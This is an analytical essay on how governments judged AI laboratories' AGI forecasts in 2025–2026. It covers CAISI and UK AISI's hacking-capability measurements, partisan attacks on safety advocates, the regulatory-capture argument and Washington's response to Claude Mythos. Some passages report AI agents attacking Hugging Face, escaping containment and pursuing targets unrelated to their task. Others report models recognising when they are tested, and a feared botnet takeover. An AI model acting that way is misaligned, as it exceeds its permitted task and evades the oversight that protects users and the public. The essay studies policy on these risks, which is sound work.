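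A new Republican majority in Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics had reason to call the office slow, since many of its studies took a year or more. But closing it saved very little money, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019.

CAISI has survived, but with considerable disruption. Its first director left in February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Its new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign models. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super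 Intelligence.

AP reports further departures but doesn't say how many. In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been filling in.

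CAISI still had strong technical staff in mid-2026, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer reports that the staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. The centre's worst shortages were of money, stable leadership and influence.

In early May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which renegotiated earlier partnerships. The agreements let the government test models before release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes, so most leading American developers were taking part.

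The agreements make it harder for the administration to say that it cannot see what the laboratories have. But a company can withdraw from them, and CAISI may not be able to keep up with new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that CAISI has the resources, and note that companies recently released six models in three months. A team testing those models one at a time would have had about two weeks for each.

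The administration then made the results harder to see. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the three agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The halt was incomplete, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June.

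Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models describe several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found fewer vulnerabilities or reported its findings privately.

### How UK AISI measured hacking ability

UK AISI's tests of hacking ability illustrate what a government gains from having its own experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes time horizons like METR's, but for self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The testers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then fitted an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons to estimate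 the doubling time.

Each model could use only 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per task. The cap understates what a model can do, but it keeps results comparable. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that the testers could not calculate a time horizon.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering appeared. The earlier rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year, and the later one nearly sixfold. UK AISI calls the change an acceleration, but some of it could be noise because the earlier estimate relied on even fewer models than the later one.

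The testers checked how much the new figure depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When they applied the same 80% standard to METR's results on software tasks, they got 4.2 months, which is reassuring because METR uses different tasks.

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend. It also could not measure their lead precisely, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

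UK AISI also has AI models attack simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

A minister who has these results does not have to rely on Anthropic's own description of Mythos. The minister also learns about the undefended networks and the six long tasks, which a company has less reason to emphasise when announcing a product.

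#### From a capability test to a forecast

The cyber results do not show when AGI will arrive. UK AISI says they do not show how the pace of progress will change or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

A forecast would have to go well beyond the measurements. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes a 150-fold increase, or about 7.2 doublings. Counting from the model's release in September 2025, a rough extrapolation puts that milestone in mid-2028 if the doubling time is 4.7 months and in mid-2030 if it is eight months. UK AISI made those two estimates of the doubling time within three months of each other. Results from newer models suggest the milestone could come sooner than either date.

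A model that passed this milestone might still not be an AGI, because it could carry out a week of hacking by itself and yet be bad at choosing a research question. To forecast AGI from such tests, an official must also judge how long the trend will last and which abilities matter, and testers have no special knowledge of either.

### Whether expertise removed the discount in Britain

Britain has technical expertise inside government at UK AISI, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, four months after UK AISI published its cyber results. This suggests that a lack of expertise is not the main reason governments discount the laboratories' claims. If it were, Britain should have discounted them less than other countries and acted sooner.

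In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal power to access models. The committee wanted a bill in the next session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. UK AISI would continue to supply technical evidence. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that UK AISI's work still depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

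On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from UK AISI's directors. The directors were highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

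Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* named a cyber security bill covering services such as health, energy and water, but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

UK AISI probably helped to change what Prime Minister Burnham believed, since he cited its letter and had asked it to publish the text. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* connects his warning to the institute's doubling times. But the institute's influence is hard to separate from that of recent events. A cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before his speech, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before it. The cyber measurements had been public since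 May and had not prompted a speech like this one by themselves.

The British case also shows that a government can believe its experts and still not legislate. Ministers might fear driving companies away, prefer an international agreement, or doubt that a British law could control American laboratories, and better measurements would not settle any of these questions.

Washington is a clearer example of technical experts having little influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to them in June. Transformer reports that the evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people close to the president.

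### Experts who come from the laboratories

Governments that want to understand frontier AI have to hire people who have worked on it, many of whom come from the laboratories. Christiano and Burns are American examples. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, previously worked at OpenAI.

Sceptics can reasonably worry that government advisers who came from the laboratories bring the laboratories' beliefs with them. People can leave a laboratory without changing what they expect of AI, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. A minister who hears the same opinion from a company and from the government's own adviser might then count it twice.

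The best reply is that others can check anyone's measurement. A critic who thinks UK AISI's staff are too excited about AI can still examine how they timed the tasks, object that only six took eight hours or more, and compare the doubling time with METR's. The staff's beliefs may still affect which tasks they choose and how they describe the results, but a critic can see and dispute those choices.

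This reply does not cover an institute's judgements, such as the directors' warning to Burnham that AI could outrun human control, which a reader cannot recalculate as one can a doubling time. Officials should give that warning more weight than a chief executive's podcast remark, because the directors have tested many companies' models and do not sell any themselves. Officials should still ask which parts of the warning rest on tests and which on opinion.

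The reply also fails when results are secret. An executive order of June 2026 told American security agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Secrecy is sensible for instructions that would help attackers. But when CAISI publishes little and the rest is classified, neither outsiders nor officials who distrust the government's experts can check whether those experts are repeating the laboratories' assumptions.

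### When "we cannot verify this" is a fair reason

Officials are right that no inspection in 2026 can confirm a forecast about 2028, but sometimes they also lack a method for testing the models that already exist. Sayash Kapoor told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even when booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made in the process.

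The answer is also fair when a government has asked a laboratory for evidence and the laboratory has refused. The refusal is some evidence against the claim, but it is far from proof of a bluff, because the laboratory may only be protecting commercial secrets.

Small countries have a better excuse than large ones for lacking technical expertise, since few of them could attract enough specialists to build their own institute. They may be able to rely on the UK's expertise instead, because Burnham has offered UK AISI's help to other governments.

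The American government has much less excuse. By May 2026, most leading developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told Congress that January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, about a third of what IFP estimates CAISI needs. It also removed a qualified director after four days and told the centre to stop publishing. If its officials now say that nobody can verify the laboratories' claims, their own decisions are part of the reason.

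The earlier example roughly shows what such a gap can cost. Without an inspection, the official spends £1 billion on the cheaper programme. With one, the programme goes ahead in 37% of cases, at an expected cost of £370 million, and the cases the inspection misses add an expected loss of £560 million. The total is £930 million, so the inspection is worth about £70 million for this decision alone, slightly more than UK AISI's annual budget. If the £5 billion programme were the only one available, an inspection would be worth about £390 million. An inspection is worth nothing if the official would make the same decision whatever the result.

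Being unable to verify a claim is no reason to think it less likely. An official who hears "we cannot verify this" should ask what access the government has requested, who would examine any evidence it received, and when they would report.

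## Hostility to safety advocates

An official may disregard good evidence about AI progress because of who else believes it. This can happen once a forecast becomes associated with one political side. At first, people of varied politics make the forecast. Then one group makes it most often and uses it to support the same demands, such as government testing before release. Opponents of those demands find it easier to deny the forecast than to argue that the policy would be wrong even if the forecast were right. Eventually, colleagues assume that anyone who repeats the forecast belongs to the other side.

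At that point, officials' statements about AGI reflect their loyalties more than the state of AI. A minister who asks ten advisers when AGI will arrive may get ten answers that don't depend on the evidence.

In a 2013 experiment, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues asked some Americans to judge from a table of results whether a skin cream had worked. They gave others the same numbers but asked whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had worked. People who saw the handgun version were more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics.

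### The dispute in Washington

Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity instead of AI safety.

In The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance warned that regulation could kill a young industry. He also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* calls this passage confusing, but economists have long made the same argument about other industries. Vance also compared AI with the steam engine and said it would never replace human beings. He expected an industrial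 revolution but ruled out its most disruptive form, and he gave little evidence about the technology for either view.

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI that August, and in October Sacks attacked Anthropic. Jack Clark had just published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he called himself both an optimist and "deeply afraid". He compared people facing AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He also made checkable claims, for instance that new models increasingly showed signs of recognising when they were being tested, and that AI was beginning to help design its successors.

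Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer. He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. His post was about Anthropic's motives and did not address Clark's claims about the models.

However, the laboratories and the safety groups were sometimes at odds. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch report from the same month, describes OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit groups that had criticised it. The head of one safety group said OpenAI seemed to think its critics belonged to a conspiracy led by Elon Musk. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might risk his career.

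#### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt found that much of their money came from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with money and time. The donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor. It replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised.

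Weiss-Blatt's map is reasonable evidence that many advocates depend on the same donors. These donors also had financial ties to the AI laboratory Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part, and Bankman-Fried's company later invested about $500 million.

Sacks had much less evidence that this money created public distrust. He pointed to a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Those figures come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which also gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, so the American figure is not unusual for a rich Western country. IPS Journal's *Tech’s own goal* cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT was released between those surveys, but donors were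 also spending heavily, so it is unclear from the rise which mattered more.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses. If the donors' campaign had shaped public opinion as Sacks described, people should mostly fear the risks the donors paid to publicise, such as human extinction.

#### Krishnan after the White House

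In an exit interview with the Financial Times on 3 July 2026, Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI," referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. He argued that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers" before each release would slow AI progress. In the quoted remarks, he discusses licensing but not when AGI might arrive.

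He said more about AI itself later that month on the legal podcast Law, disrupted. He wrongly described Biden's AI policy as "purely focused on existential risks", when Biden's order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. But he then said that "we are riding this exponent", that models would keep getting better faster, and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical, all views that an Anthropic executive could have expressed.

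Krishnan also discussed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, calling it perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, a danger "that people have long talked about". He noted that leading closed models had refused to help Hugging Face defend itself and that a Chinese open-weight model had helped, and he concluded that America needed better open-weight models. Safety advocates accepted much the same facts but took such incidents as a reason for tighter control.

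By September 2026 the dispute over AI no longer followed party lines. The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026) describes the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon attacking the technology companies at the same conference. Sanders told the audience that, according to experts, AI might do anything people can do, only better, within a few years. In the same month Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, accused effective altruists of using such fears to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning of how their language can mask self-interest, though Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on how fast AI models improve.

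### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry's shaping of rules to its own advantage. Vance raised it as a question, and Sacks made it an accusation. As a reason to discount short timelines, it runs:

- Frontier laboratories ask for safety rules.
- Complying with rules costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one.
- The rules would therefore protect the laboratories from smaller rivals.
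- The laboratories describe AI as dangerous and near in order to get them.
- Officials should therefore disregard the forecasts.

Compliance often takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue even in late 2025. This difference can protect Anthropic from competition only if the start-up also has to comply.

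| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Laboratories' positions | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to modify | Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Start-up investors opposed it; the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or European commitments to count instead | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, still feared harm to start-ups; the governor signed it |
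| Demis Hassabis's industry body (2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Altman and Musk in favour | Krishnan welcomed it |

SB 1047 would have made developers write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. Most large laboratories opposed it, which makes it doubtful that incumbents wanted the bill to protect them from competition. Investors in start-ups had the better objection that the bill could reduce the supply of models with published weights, which many start-ups build on. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with it, so it might have avoided publishing any model the law covered.

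Krishnan exaggerated this objection on *Law, disrupted*, saying that the bill would have made open-source models illegal in practice because chief executives would have faced "personal criminal liability" for what happened. The bill that reached the governor relied on civil penalties. An earlier draft had threatened developers with perjury charges for false statements to the regulator, but legislators removed that provision.

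SB 53 is a better test of Sacks's accusation because Anthropic had endorsed the bill a month earlier. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and frontier developers to report serious incidents. Dario Amodei replied on 21 October 2025 that the law's $500 million threshold spares start-ups from the heaviest duties. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also said it preferred a single federal standard to differing state laws.

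Amodei answers the charge about start-ups well, since a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempts most of them. His reply is less convincing about large rivals. Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law would add little work for it and more for a competitor that had published less. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs also acknowledged that the law made allowances for start-ups, but argued that rules on how companies develop AI could still entrench the biggest ones.

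The industry body looks easier to capture than either Californian bill. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American securities brokers (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). The largest companies have most of the relevant expertise, so they would probably greatly influence the new body's rules. Krishnan nonetheless called the proposal "a wonderful proposal" and compared it with the film industry's body for rating its own films. He thought the industry was best placed to do the work and wanted the rules to cover very few models. Those are respectable reasons, but Vance's question about who benefits applies to this body at least as much as to SB 53.

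Bad motives would not prove the laboratories' warnings false, because a company can profit from rules against a real danger. CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and in the 1980s DuPont, their largest maker, came to support international limits on them when it stood to gain from selling substitutes.

Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that Krishnan became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz in 2021 and that Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. If officials discount Anthropic's forecasts because incumbents can gain from regulation, they should also discount these investors' reassurances, because investors in AI start-ups can lose money from it.

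### Criticism from the left

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies' power, also distrusts talk of AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because such a vague and grand goal can take priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change.

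AI Now argues that the prospect of AGI sustains investment and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. It thinks warnings of extinction have the same effect as promises of abundance, since both make AI seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, considers AI's problems widespread and growing but sees no "digital demon" among them.

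Sacks and AI Now both give short timelines little weight, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Sacks wanted fewer rules and faster construction, while AI Now wants governments to challenge the companies' power and the course of AI development. Sacks also thought warnings of doom had turned the public against the industry, whereas AI Now thinks they promote the industry's products.

Some evidence counts against the idea that warnings about the future distract people from present harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments with 10,800 participants that tested it. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public worry rather than government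 priorities, and a ministry with twenty AI specialists may well have to choose between working on existential risk and working on immediate harms.

The claim that belief in imminent AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect present harms does not fit the Trump administration very well. Its leading AI advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent in 2025, yet the administration was trying to block most state regulation of AI, including rules on present harms.

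AI Now also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This survey is a better reason to doubt the forecast than any argument about who benefits from it, because researchers who saw AGI approaching would presumably have answered differently. But the companies can add new methods while they scale, and the survey is older than most of the measurements that now suggest faster progress.

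*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) accepts that the companies' leaders may be calling for a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warns that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Officials who share AI Now's concerns about power could take the same position, because a company close to AGI would have more power over workers and governments than one selling chatbots.

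### GPT-2, the pause letter and false alarms

Critics often say that safety advocates have raised the alarm before and nothing happened. Common examples are OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued text it was given. The company published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive content and spam as possible misuses, and described its decision as an experiment. News outlets ran headlines that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

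OpenAI had overestimated the near-term danger, or at least had guarded against misuse that it then did not find. But it had not forecast AGI, and the precaution lasted nine months. Its staff also acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, so they expected to gain time at most. The technology analyst Benedict Evans notes that OpenAI later kept its models closed because of such dangers, but that Meta and Chinese companies then released very capable open ones. Those releases show that one company's restraint did not keep the technology scarce, but they don't settle whether the technology was harmless.

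The Future of Life Institute published an open letter two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and that nobody, including its developers, could reliably understand, predict or control it. They asked whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but gave no date for AGI or a catastrophe.

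The laboratories did not pause, and civilisation had not collapsed six months later. That cannot refute the letter, because six months was the length of the proposed pause and the letter gave no date for a disaster. Without a date, its signatories cannot claim a successful forecast either. Some of them also undermined the letter by their own conduct. Elon Musk signed it in the month he incorporated xAI, which went on to train models more powerful than GPT-4.

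*AI 2027* is a fairer target because it gave dates. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan reacted angrily when one author moved his date later. Marcus adds that Vance had mentioned the scenario by name, and thinks officials should have treated it as fiction from the start. Officials may reasonably trust forecasters less after a missed date, but they should then compare the miss with forecasts from skeptics of short timelines, including Krishnan's claim that events had disproved imminent AGI.

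### How much twenty like-minded advocates count for

Safety advocates who read the same essays, attend the same conferences and depend on the same donors are no more independent of one another than the laboratories are. Sceptics are therefore right to treat agreement among them as weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people, and statisticians can estimate how much weaker.

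Suppose each of n people makes a judgement with the same typical error, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they all make the same error. Averaging the judgements is then as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 20 advocates with a correlation of 0.5, this is

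20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9.

Adding more advocates hardly helps, because their judgements can never count for more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand signatures on an open letter would count for slightly less than two independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 advocates would count for about seven.

Suppose the official who began with a 10% chance of AGI within five years hears forecasts from twenty advocates, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the forecasts were independent, they would raise the estimate to more than 99%. If together they are worth only 1.9 independent forecasts, they raise it to about 19%. The official should discount their agreement heavily but, as with the laboratories' announcements, distrust alone is no reason to go below 10%.

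The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Agreement does not prove that people's errors are correlated, since people can also agree because they are right, as astronomers do about the next eclipse. Shared funding and friendships make a high correlation plausible, but the best evidence would be a record of the advocates' forecasts being wrong in the same direction. The formula also applies to their opponents, so twenty venture capitalists who invest in the same start-ups and read one another's posts may provide only about two independent opinions.

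#### Opinions and measurements

Applying this discount to measurements as well as opinions is a mistake. A researcher who fears extinction and an investor who dismisses that risk will get much the same result if they run the same model on the same tasks and count its successes. The result's accuracy does not depend on whether the researcher believes in effective altruism or how many of the researcher's friends repeat it.

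Measurements can also have correlated errors, but these come from shared tasks and methods, not from the testers' social ties. Officials can reduce the problem by comparing tests that use different tasks, as UK AISI did when it compared its hacking results with METR's software results.

METR is a good example because a sceptic could easily assign it to the safety camp. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026 because he feared that current AI systems were not safe enough to improve themselves. Yet METR has published results unwelcome to people with short timelines. In a 2025 randomised trial, it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. It then reported that AI agents often wrote working code that people could not easily use without changes. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* quotes this finding while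 arguing that progress was still rapid.

An official who suspects a tester of bias should examine the tasks or pay someone else to repeat the test. An official who dislikes the tester would reject the result whether AI research was accelerating or had stalled, so the dislike cannot help the official tell which is happening.

Officials can accept evidence of rapid progress without adopting safety advocates' policies. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence would arrive soon, but he considered most proposals for governing it premature. He preferred measures that would make AI products more reliable today as well as reduce catastrophic risks. In October 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised alarmism without solutions and told the laboratories to take responsibility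 for their risks, while announcing that Washington would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

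## How Washington responded in 2026 to a demonstration and to a call to slow down

In 2026 the Trump administration had to respond to two kinds of evidence about AI. In the spring Anthropic had a model that was already unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so officials could worry about it without believing any forecast. In September the heads of the leading laboratories warned about what their next models might do and asked for help slowing down.

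### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The company's briefings to the administration alarmed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fourteen months earlier, in Paris, Vance had dismissed hand-wringing about safety.

Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS says in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* that the model "spooked the federal government", partly because of the threat to the government's own computer systems. The newspaper also reports that the administration showed interest in negotiating AI guardrails with China when Trump visited Beijing that spring, after Anthropic's announcement.

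The White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Companies would volunteer models for government testing, possibly up to 90 days before release, and the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing security weaknesses. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present. He called it off a few hours beforehand, having spoken with David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

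One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An industry source made the more practical objection that nobody could say what the Treasury knew about software security. The objection was fair, though the agencies that normally do this work were short of money or access to Mythos.

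None of these objections was about whether AGI was near, or whether Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed.

Trump signed an order on 2 June, twelve days after the postponement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the result as a voluntary system in which the government examines frontier models before public release. Officials worked out the details over the summer and classified them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learns about each model or what it does if it finds something alarming.

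The administration had a signed order about two months after Anthropic's announcement. Slow planning cycles hardly mattered, because Trump could act without Congress, through existing agencies and with companies that were mostly willing to cooperate.

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Other parts of the government were in dispute with Anthropic at the same time. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon tried to label it a security risk. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also mentions the government's temporary ban on one of Anthropic's advanced models.

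Anyone who disliked Anthropic could easily have dismissed Mythos as a publicity stunt before a share sale, but the administration responded to the model anyway. However, the officials most alarmed by Mythos were not the ones leading the dispute with the company. Bessent got on better with Anthropic than Pete Hegseth did, so there is little sign that the evidence led any individual to overcome a dislike of the company. The dispute shows only that hostility in one department did not stop the rest of the government from acting.

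### Whether Mythos changed anyone's timeline

Officials could take Mythos seriously without changing their minds about AGI, because a model can be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at deciding what to research. The June order dealt with the ability to find software flaws. Most of what the administration did in the spring fits the narrower conclusion that AI had become a serious cyber risk.

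Some officials may have gone further. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that by September, Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the people around Trump most concerned about an unchecked intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The source also said that "most of the administration is accelerationist". This is weak evidence of what any official privately believed, because it comes from one unnamed person in an industry that was lobbying the government. Sriram Krishnan's remarks in July about accelerating progress are stronger evidence because he made them publicly, but he spoke after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Mythos may not have been what persuaded him.

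Mythos was some evidence about timelines, whatever officials made of it, because it did much better than UK AISI's earlier trend predicted. Take the official who put the chance of AGI within five years at 14%. Suppose a model would beat the trend this clearly with probability 0.4 if AGI were that close and 0.2 if it were not (the figures are invented). The official's estimate should then rise to about 25%:

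(0.14 × 0.4) / (0.14 × 0.4 + 0.86 × 0.2) = 0.056 / 0.228 ≈ 25%

That is almost exactly the level that would justify the £5 billion programme in the earlier example. An official who treated Mythos only as a matter for the cybersecurity agencies would have stayed at 14% and never reconsidered the programme.

### The call for a slower pace

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to establish international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned online that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post drew more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

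In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

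This forecast is more useful than most because it includes a mechanism, a scale and a period (March to September 2027). But like Anthropic's forecast for late 2026, it describes only what "could" happen.

Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
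- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 but now wanted one. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, whereas current ones misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

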